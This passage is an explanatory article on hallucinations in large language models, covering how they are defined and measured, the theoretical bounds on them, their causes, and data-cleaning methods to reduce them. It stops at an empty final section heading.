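# Methods for Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models, Grouped by the Causes They Target

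## What a hallucination is and how it is measured

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to text. A hallucination is a plausible statement by such a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model should be following. Examples include a court case that no court ever heard and a dosage that appears nowhere in the patient's file. People act on these statements. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin keeps a catalogue of legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content. It held 1,459 decisions when Fortune (2026) reported on it in May, and was growing by about five a day.

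Hallucinations have several causes, and many methods for reducing them target just one. Developers can clean the text a model learns from, supply documents that contain the answer, or stop rewarding guesses. They can also change how a system picks words from the model's predictions, or ask the model the same question several times and compare its answers. Other methods look for errors in the finished answer, whatever their cause. Researchers have to count hallucinations to tell whether a method works, and their ways of counting give very different numbers.

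### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, usually many billions of numbers, which developers set in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in a vast body of text from the tokens before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in a likely way. During post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, so that it responds to a question instead of, for example, continuing with more questions.

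Given a user's question, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A simple procedure picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. Each answer is one draw, or sample, from a very large set of possible answers, so a user who asks again may get a different one.

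Nothing in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. For example, a question from one benchmark (a standard test) for language models is about the higher heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A model that has processed a lot of technical prose has had thousands of chances to learn that a number belongs in this position and roughly what such numbers look like. Both 24.8 and 28.0 read equally well, so whether the model gives 24.8 more probability depends on how well it learned this particular figure, which may have appeared only a few times in its training text. If the model generates "28" first, it predicts every later token from text that already contains the mistake. Training also makes some of these errors more likely, partly because of the data and partly because of how developers score answers.

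A chatbot is usually more than its model, though. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the trained model from the deployed system around it, which may search the web or look up stored documents. The facts in an answer can come from the model's parameters or from text in the prompt, so a measurement of the model alone may not predict well how a product that searches first will perform.

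### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

"28.0" is a factual error because it doesn't match the facts about the world. A faithfulness error is a departure from a text the model is working from. Suppose a user pastes in the minutes of a meeting that moved a deadline to 3 May, and the model's summary gives 13 May. Wider knowledge would not have prevented this error, since the right date was in the prompt.

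One answer can be both at once, but the two come apart easily. If the minutes misname the company's founder and the summary repeats the mistake, the summary is faithful and factually wrong. If the summary silently puts in the right name, it is true and unfaithful. (A lawyer summarising a contract would want the first behaviour. A student asking about the company would want the second.)

In early language research, "hallucination" referred only to generated text that strayed from a source, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026). When large language models arrived, researchers extended the term to falsehoods about the world, then to answers that conflict with the user's instructions or with themselves. Kim and colleagues also audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found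 that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

Their own definition of a hallucination, a confident incorrect answer, is stricter than most. They reject fluency as the test of plausibility because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. Instead, they consider whether the answer gives the reader a cue to check it, as "I'm not sure, but maybe 28.0" does.

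This choice affects the results considerably. Kim and colleagues took questions that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had failed, and asked each one again in about ten different wordings. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 98% of the failures counted as hallucinations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the shares became 68% and 32%. Part of that shift comes from a lenient rule. If the model answered no version of a question correctly, a single expression of doubt under any wording removed the question from the hallucination count, even if the original answer had been confident.

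### Abstention, calibration and the choice of denominator

Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It helps only if the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and that depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Even if such a model answers few questions correctly, readers can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

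A hallucination rate is a fraction, and benchmarks define both its numerator and its denominator differently. The numerator may count false answers to short questions, or claims in a long answer that a document does not support. The denominator may count all the questions, only the questions the model attempted, every separate claim it made, or only the questions it did not answer correctly. Benchmarks also test different tasks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported results on FACTS, a suite that scores grounding (tying statements to a source), search, recall from the model's own parameters, and questions about images. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. At about the same time, it also led AA-Omniscience, a test of recall alone, with a score of 13 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. These two scores cannot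 be converted into each other.

### AA-Omniscience and its current standings

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity. Models answer without documents or search, and they are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A separate model sorts each response into one of four classes. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the exact value is uncertain without a reference table counts as not attempted.

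Three measures follow from the four counts:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The rate excludes every question the model got right. A model that attempts 100 questions and gets 90 right therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, because all ten of its failures are wrong answers. A model that never answers has a rate of 0%. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, not how likely a user is to see a false answer.

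The net score handles guessing better than plain accuracy, which rewards any guess that might be right. A guess with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 to the net score on average, so guessing helps only when *p* is above one half. The net score's weakness is that a model that always abstained would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 at the 2025 launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that no real model came close to always abstaining, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

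Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* keeps these definitions. It launched in October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it and older figures are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its "max" setting, leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. The difference between those two numbers is the share of questions answered wrongly, 12%. Of every 100 questions, the model did not get 21 right and answered 12 of those wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Both published figures are whole numbers, so rounding alone allows anything from 51% to 63%. The same results also give two other valid hallucination rates, 12% of all questions and, leaving partial answers aside, 13% of the answers the model gave.

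Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its "medium" setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, 4%. Its accuracy can't be calculated from this rate alone, but the net scores set an upper limit. The three highest, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means an accuracy of at most about 65%.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
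|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), at the highest accuracy the ranking allows | 65 | 1.4 | 33.6 | 4% | 64 |
| Imaginary model that always answers | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| Imaginary model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

So Fable 5.2 gives at least 14 more right answers per 100 questions, but also at least eight more wrong ones. Carbon rarely states a falsehood, but it does not fully answer at least a third of the questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. If Carbon's accuracy really is 65%, it overtakes Fable 5.2 once a wrong answer does about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. That threshold is higher if Carbon's accuracy is lower. A model that abstains reliably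 also suits a system with search, as Jackson and colleagues point out, because each abstention can trigger a lookup.

A low rate does not by itself show that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark rises strongly with size among models whose parameters are public, so the small model probably ranks well because it often abstains. The same report labels the Fable scores "fallback" because Anthropic's service can pass questions flagged by its safety filter to another Claude model. With the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of the tasks in the company's wider set of tests. Strictly speaking, the Fable scores therefore measure a deployed system rather than a single model.

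Changes in the hallucination rate over time can also be misleading. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5 at 65.4% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 63.6%, and its successor Fable 5.1 at 67.2% and 72.6%. Although the rate rose by nine points, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right answers rose by the same amount, so the net score stayed at about 43.

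The longer trend is clearer. At launch only three models had a net score above zero, the highest being Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead through higher accuracy, which The Decoder put at 14 points above the previous best, Grok 4's 39%. Together with its net score of 13, that accuracy implies that it gave wrong answers to roughly 85% of the questions it did not get right. A year later the rate for another Google model is 4%. The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, but removing easy questions could hardly account for a gap that large.

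### Invented references

For years, the standard example of a hallucination was a reference to a scholarly work that does not exist. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely invent citations. Some other recent models still invent them. Stephen Turner, discussing the study in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), interprets its results to mean that the leading models' rate of fake citations is at or near zero.

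The citation test came from a study in which Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and called the finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the one on fabricated citations, while 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Two other kinds of hallucination, errors in niche subjects and invented package names (where a model writes code that calls a software library that does not exist), had only weakened. Because the verdict is based on the trend across all the models, an expired finding can still be true of particular ones.

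Published papers lag well behind the newest models. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Better models will not remove those references, so later readers and AI systems will keep finding them.

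A model can also cite a real source but misreport what it contains. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) compared AI tools with a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Three tools received all 102 articles from the review. They correctly identified the 18 that discuss the pattern at length, but also put 40% to 79% of the 84 that mention it only in passing into the same category. Two experts then judged the tools' written syntheses without knowing which tool wrote each one. They found the texts largely accurate, with some unsupported claims, quotation errors and overstatements of how far the literature agrees.

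## The causes of hallucination and the methods that answer to each

The same false statement can have different causes. If a model gives 28.0 as the heating value of coal coke, when the correct figure is 24.8, it may have learned the wrong figure from a faulty web page. The correct figure may instead have been too rare in its training text for it to learn, or the model may give 24.8 nine times out of ten and 28.0 on the tenth. Correcting the web page would help only in the first case.

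### Five causes and their methods

The training data may be false, outdated or mismatched to the task. For example, a model asked who runs a company may name the person who ran it ten years ago, because most of the text about the company dates from then. Mismatched data are harder to notice. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, point to collections of human-written summaries that contain facts absent from the documents they summarise. A model trained on these summaries learns to add facts that the source document doesn't contain.

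Knowledge may also be missing from the data, or too rare for the model to learn. When asked what PGGB stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. The example comes from *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai.

Another cause is training and tests that reward guessing. On a typical test, a model that can narrow a date only to autumn might earn a point by answering "30 September" but earns nothing for "sometime in autumn".

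Sometimes the model has the knowledge, but the request or the decoding (the procedure that picks each token from the model's predictions) fails to draw it out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK with no commentary allowed, answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, goes through the word letter by letter and counts one.

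Finally, answers vary at random from one sample to the next. In an illustration by Pesaranghader and Li, a model answers the same question about a company's profit margin five times, giving 18.5% four times and 22% once.

| Cause | Methods that act on it | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| False, outdated or mismatched training data | Cleaning and selecting the data | The text the model learns from |
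| Missing or rare knowledge | Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers | The facts available in the prompt |
| Rewards for guessing | New rewards in training and new scoring rules in tests | The score for a wrong answer compared with an abstention |
| Knowledge the model has but does not produce | Prompting and decoding rules | The wording of the request, or the choice of tokens |
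| Random variation between samples | Ensembles: several answers, from one model or several, combined into one | The number of answers behind the final one |

Detection and correction are not in the table because they don't target a cause. A detector scores an answer or a claim by how likely it is to be a hallucination. A detector that checks dates against an encyclopedia, for example, works the same way whether an error came from bad data or chance. Correction then rewrites or removes the faulty claim. Both can catch errors that the other methods miss, but they don't change what the model will write next time.

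One error can have several causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday was probably missing or rare in the training text, the model guessed instead of abstaining, and its guesses varied by chance. A vote among the three answers would not have helped, since none was right. The model could have answered correctly if given a document containing the date, or replied "I don't know" if its training had rewarded abstention.

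### Why clean training data still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues proved that removing every false statement from the training data would not end hallucination in a base model, one that has been through pretraining only. They showed that a base model that is bad at recognising valid statements must also generate false ones.

The proof splits all the plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. After pretraining, the model gives each statement *x* a probability p̂(*x*). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E, which is the chance that a statement it generates is false.

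Any such generator can also serve as a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. The items here are a mixture. Half are valid statements, each as frequent as in real text, and half are errors picked at random from E. The classifier looks up p̂(*x*) for each item and labels it valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. (A model that spread its entire output evenly over the errors would give each one exactly this probability.) The share of items with the wrong label is err_iiv, short for the error on the "Is-It-Valid" problem. The bound is then:

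err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last symbol, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold and the share of real text that consists of those same statements.

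The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each one implies errors in generation. It accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. Mistakes of this kind therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier may also reject valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of real text. They are then 15% of the mixture and add 15 percentage points to err_iiv. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% consists of errors.

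A small example shows how tight the bound can be. One person's birthday is absent from the training text and the model cannot abstain, so one date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the mixture, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

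The bound is informative only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, it could fit the training text better by multiplying their probabilities by one constant and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. A large δ therefore leaves room for an easy improvement of the kind pretraining is designed to find. As evidence, they reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning (training on scores for its own answers) was less so. This evidence is indirect because the measurements are of confidence in options A to D, not of δ itself.

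### Facts that appear only once

Calculating the general bound requires knowing err_iiv. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues instead use the singleton rate, which anyone with the training text could calculate. It is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

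The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 100 times, and 20 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further mentions would be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess among 365 dates is almost always wrong. The people mentioned once are used to estimate how much the text is missing. A good model could memorise their birthdays, so the errors need not be about them.

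The full theorem for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%, and has correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates each, 2/|E_c| is about half a percentage point. The term with N is larger when there is less training data. With a million examples it subtracts almost 12 points, so for a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%, even when δ is zero. With a billion examples it subtracts half a point, and the minimum rises to about 19%. The figure of 20% is an approximation for very large training sets.

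A calibrated model can come close to this floor but can hardly go below it. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the data. For the remaining questions, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With enough data, its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) provides some experimental support. Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training set in simulations, and hallucination changed as the theory predicts.

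*Innovation* (2026) proves that a model that gives probability to statements beyond its training text must hallucinate at a comparable rate, even if that text is very large. One form of the earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probabilities behave. *Innovation* does not need that assumption.

All these results hold even if the training text contains no false statements. Cleaning the text still matters, because Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when it contains falsehoods that the model can copy. But cleaning doesn't lower the minimum error rate, which depends on which facts the text leaves out. Retrieval addresses that cause by supplying a document with the missing fact, such as a birthday, when the question is asked.

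The floor also applies only where there is no pattern to learn. Larger models stop making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a pet's birthday, which no amount of general knowledge can predict. Many real facts are partly predictable. A model that has learned some chemistry can rule out most values for the heat content of coke, but it can't rule out 28.0.

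A model can also fail where a pattern exists, because it is the wrong kind of model. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, a design from the 1980s that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" using only the words "out of". If both sentences are equally common and the only endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put the miscounted Ds in this group too, and treat DeepSeek-R1 as a better model for the task. But the miscount could equally well be grouped with knowledge that the prompt failed to draw out, since R1 succeeds by writing the letters down. Whether the model lacks an ability or the prompt fails to elicit it therefore depends partly on what one counts as the model.

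### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a broader conclusion than Kalai et al. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) places the two arguments in separate families. Kalai et al. argue from classification, while Xu et al. argue from computability, the study of what any computer program can do. A third family treats models as lossy compressors of knowledge, which lose some facts as a compressed photograph loses detail.

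The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns a simplified formal world in which the model and the truth are both computable functions. The model returns some output for every input, and the true function, *f*, gives the one correct output for every input. The model may train on any finite number of correct examples, for any finite time. It counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input.

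The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible input. It then defines *f* to differ from row 0 on input 0, from row 1 on input 1, and so on down the diagonal, so every row is wrong about at least one input. With a slight change, *f* also differs from each row on all later inputs, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The argument also works for a single model, whatever its design, training data or prompts.

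The weak point is how Xu and colleagues construct *f*. They build it from the models' own outputs so that it contradicts them. This proves that no model can match every computable function, which rules out a universal problem solver. But *f* need not resemble chemistry or case law, and the theorem gives no error rate for either. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. That is a large step, because a question that a model gets wrong may be one that no user would ever ask.

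Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a system that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8. Under the theorem's definition, it would still hallucinate constantly, because *f* has one correct output per input and "I don't know" is rarely that output. But the system never states a falsehood, so it never hallucinates if only plausible falsehoods count as hallucinations. Both results hold because they define hallucination differently.

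A model can also get around the pretraining bound by abstaining. Suppose real text gives a person's birthday half the time and says it is unknown the other half. A model that always abstains on this question makes no errors, but its δ is 0.5, which cancels the rest of the bound. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, though it no longer matches how often people state a date. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, concluded that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, although tests that score "I don't know" as badly as an error work against this.

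The database with a calculator sacrifices usefulness because it answers very few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by others on this trade-off, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Some reviews claim more than these theorems prove. Kazlaris, Antoniou and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Insight*, call hallucinations "mathematically inevitable", and Pesaranghader and Li write that no combination of methods can eliminate them. That is a reasonable expectation for a system that must answer every question, but neither the pretraining bound nor the diagonal argument proves it for a system that may abstain.

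### Other ways of sorting causes and methods

According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues already linked methods to causes in the data, in training and at inference, the stage at which a finished model answers. Alansari and Luqman's own survey sorts causes by six stages of development but methods by four kinds of technique, so a reader who has traced an error to its stage still has to work out which technique fits.

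Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, list ten causes across the three stages of data, training and inference. Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, divide causes among the model, its training data and the context in which someone uses it. They tested their scheme on extracting data from financial documents. Kazlaris and colleagues sort methods by technique into six groups: training, architecture, prompts, checks after generation, diagnosis of the model's internal workings, and agents that carry out several steps and use tools. These schemes can put the same problem in quite different categories.

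| Problem | By stage | By model, data and context | By technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty training data | Data | Data | Training methods |
| Questions beyond the training data | Inference | Data | Retrieval, under architecture |
| Vague requests | Inference | Context | Prompts |
| Poor choice of tokens | Inference | Model | Decoding, under architecture |
| Random variation between samples | No entry of its own | Model, as part of decoding | Consistency checks after generation |

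Sorting causes by stage makes it easy to see who can act on them. A hospital that rents access to a finished model cannot change its data or pretraining, so it can go straight to the causes at inference. The stages are less help in choosing a method there. Lamba and colleagues distinguish prevention, which changes the data or the training, from mitigation, which improves an answer that already exists. Retrieval and prompting do neither, since they act before the answer exists and leave the model unchanged. The survey does include a category for prevention at inference, but its definition of prevention does not cover it. The scheme also has no clear place for rewards for guessing. Its three training causes are overfitting, poor fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and architecture, and none of them covers how tests score a model that declines to answer.

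The evidence behind the scheme is thin for a survey of such a large field. Lamba and colleagues found 157 articles and kept 30. Of the 112 that passed the first screening, they dropped 58 because the full text was unavailable, so availability shaped the final selection more than relevance did. They acknowledge that their focused selection may miss newer or more specialised techniques.

The division into model, data and context is the most useful of the three for someone facing a particular error. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of an error caused by outdated data, which retrieval would fix directly, while retraining the model would be wasteful. They do not claim that the scheme can assign each error a single root cause. A warning sign, such as disagreement between samples, only makes some causes more probable than others. The scheme also doesn't separate its methods cleanly. Self-consistency,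 which involves asking the same question several times and keeping the most frequent answer, is listed under both prompting and decoding, though it needs neither a special prompt nor a new rule for choosing tokens.

Kazlaris and colleagues group papers by technique, which is the easiest feature to identify, so their scheme has the widest coverage. Their abstract refers to more than 300 studies, and the six groups are based on 221 of them. Prompt engineering is the most common technique, which they attribute to its low cost and to its not needing retraining. But most of the papers combine several techniques, and Kazlaris and colleagues found it hard to tell which one was the main method and how much it contributed to the result. The groups also mix methods that solve unrelated problems. Retrieval and decoding rules both count as changes to the architecture, although retrieval adds new facts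 and a decoding rule can only select from the model's existing candidate tokens.

The surveys even disagree about what to call the types of error. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source text and extrinsic if it adds something the source does not support. Kazlaris and colleagues equate intrinsic hallucinations with factual errors and extrinsic ones with faithfulness errors. A summary that changes a deadline from 3 May to 13 May is intrinsic by Alansari and Luqman's definition but would be extrinsic by Kazlaris and colleagues'.

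Grouping by cause can help explain a disagreement about temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Lamba and colleagues list low temperature as a cause of hallucination, because it favours the most probable token even when that token is wrong, and later text then builds on the mistake. Pesaranghader and Li warn about high temperature and recommend a low one for factual questions. Both can be right because they are considering different errors. If the model gives the correct figure, 24.8, the highest probability and the wrong figure, 28.0, a little less, lowering the temperature removes most of the wrong answers. If faulty data have made 28.0 the most probable figure, lowering the temperature makes the model give that wrong answer nearly every time.

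## Cleaning and selecting the training data

If a faulty web page makes 28.0 the most probable heating value for coal coke, the most direct remedy is to remove the page before training. Developers have so much pretraining text that programs must do nearly all the cleaning, but fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to check and rewrite the examples one at a time. Most experiments on how cleaning affects hallucination use fine-tuning, because it is practical to repeat the training with and without the faulty examples.

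### The steps of a cleaning pipeline

| Step | Error it should prevent | How developers find the bad items |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sources by quality | Falsehoods from unreliable pages | Lists of bad sites, or a classifier that separates reference works from random web pages |
| Removing duplicates | A mistake that gains weight because many sites copied it | Matching digital fingerprints for exact copies, shared runs of words for near copies |
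| Repairing mismatched examples | Faithfulness errors that the model learns from targets that go beyond their source | Checking each sentence of the target against the source |
| Updating stale facts | Answers that used to be true | Comparing dated statements with a current database |

A quality classifier scores how well a page is written, so a well-edited page with a wrong figure passes. Filtering out false sentences also can't fix some faults, because no false sentence causes them. Lamba and colleagues cite models that responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne, where local foods, drinks and names would have fitted better. The cause is too much Western text in the training data, and the remedy is to change the mix of sources.

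Removing duplicates can make training data more or less accurate. Suppose 500 sites copied one table that wrongly gives a value as 28.0, while 20 independent references give the correct value, 24.8. The wrong value outnumbers the correct one 25 to 1 before deduplication but is outnumbered 20 to 1 afterwards. If the copied table had been correct and the 20 references wrong, deduplication would have made the wrong value the more common one.

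Outdated facts are hard to remove from training data because deleting old pages would also delete historical information. If a fact changes after pretraining, the developer has to train the model further, which has its own risk.

### Targets that say more than their source

In a fine-tuning example for summarisation, the target is the summary that the model should learn to write. Targets containing facts that the source text doesn't support teach a model to add facts of its own. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found that such targets were common in several widely used datasets.

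XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with their opening sentences, which serve as the summaries. Journalists wrote these sentences as introductions, so they often contain true information that the rest of the article does not. For example, one gives 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, though the rest of the article never mentions the year. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked people to check summaries by models trained on XSum. More than 70% contained something that the article did not support, and over 90% of the information added from outside the article was false. One model, for instance, changed the first name of the candidate Zac Goldsmith to "Nigel". The models seem to have learned from the journalists' sentences to add details, but without the knowledge needed to get them right. This explanation is plausible,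 but Maynez and colleagues did not train the same models on cleaned summaries, so they could not measure how much of the problem came from the data.

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a clean dataset for describing tables. A program first paired Wikipedia tables with sentences that seemed related, for example because they shared numbers. Annotators found no support for about 30% of the sentences. For the others, they highlighted the supporting table cells and deleted every phrase that those cells did not support. The deletions changed 85.3% of sentences and cut the average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. These figures mostly reflect the automatic pairing, since Wikipedia's editors never meant the sentences as captions. Models trained on the clean sentences still added unsupported details. Human judges found 76.2% of the best model's sentences faithful, compared with 93.6% of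 the human-written ones. Clean targets are therefore not enough, and the experiment does not show how much they help because it did not include a model trained on the original sentences.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison using three dialogue datasets in which people discuss a topic with the help of a text about it. Two linguists judged 200 responses from each dataset and found that 62% to 67% went beyond the text. After training on these datasets, GPT-2 went beyond the text in 79% to 82% of its responses. The study counted all such responses as hallucinations, even when the added facts were true, and more than half of the hallucinated human responses expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A chatbot that learns from them to write "I love surfing" is making a false claim, even though a person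 who writes it is not hallucinating in the ordinary sense.

Largely the same team then repaired one of the datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, in *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers edited 84.7% of the better-informed speaker's responses. For example, they replaced a claim to love surfing with a reminder that the speaker is a bot, followed by a fact about surfers from the source text. In a check of 500 edited responses, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. The team also trained T5 on each version and asked people to rate 200 of its responses. Hallucinations appeared in 55.8% of responses with the original data and 23.2% with the edited data, which was only about a third as large.

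This controlled experiment found a large effect that carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, the T5 trained on edited data hallucinated in 41.0% of responses, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. But the workers also added admissions of ignorance where the source text had no answer, so the improvement may not come only from removing unsupported claims. The remaining hallucination rate of 23.2% is about four times the 5.6% of edited responses that were still faulty, so much of the remaining hallucination must have other causes.

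### Deleting a bad example or repairing it

Deleting faulty examples takes less work than editing them, and it works if enough good ones remain. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) cites a filter that removed summaries with unsupported names and other entities. It kept 99% of the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, 92% of Newsroom and 66% of XSum.

Hospital records are much worse. The same paper uses the summary of each patient's stay as the target and all the earlier notes as the source. A program matched each summary sentence with one to five sentences from the notes. It counted the summary sentence as supported if the notes contained all its medical entities, such as drugs and diagnoses, and a similarity score was at least 0.75. Of about a million summary sentences, 59% failed this test, so a strict filter would have discarded most of the data.

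The researchers therefore trained a second model to repair the sentences that had failed. They corrupted supported sentences by swapping in wrong entities and deleting words, then trained the model to restore the originals using the notes. In one case, the model removed two cough medicines that the notes did not mention and added a breathing device that they did. Both automatic measures and human judges rated summarisers trained on the repaired data as more faithful and more informative than those trained on the original or filtered data. However, the patient may well have received the cough medicines, so the repair does not make the records truer. It teaches the summariser to stay with its source, which prevents faithfulness errors but not necessarily factual ones.

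### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

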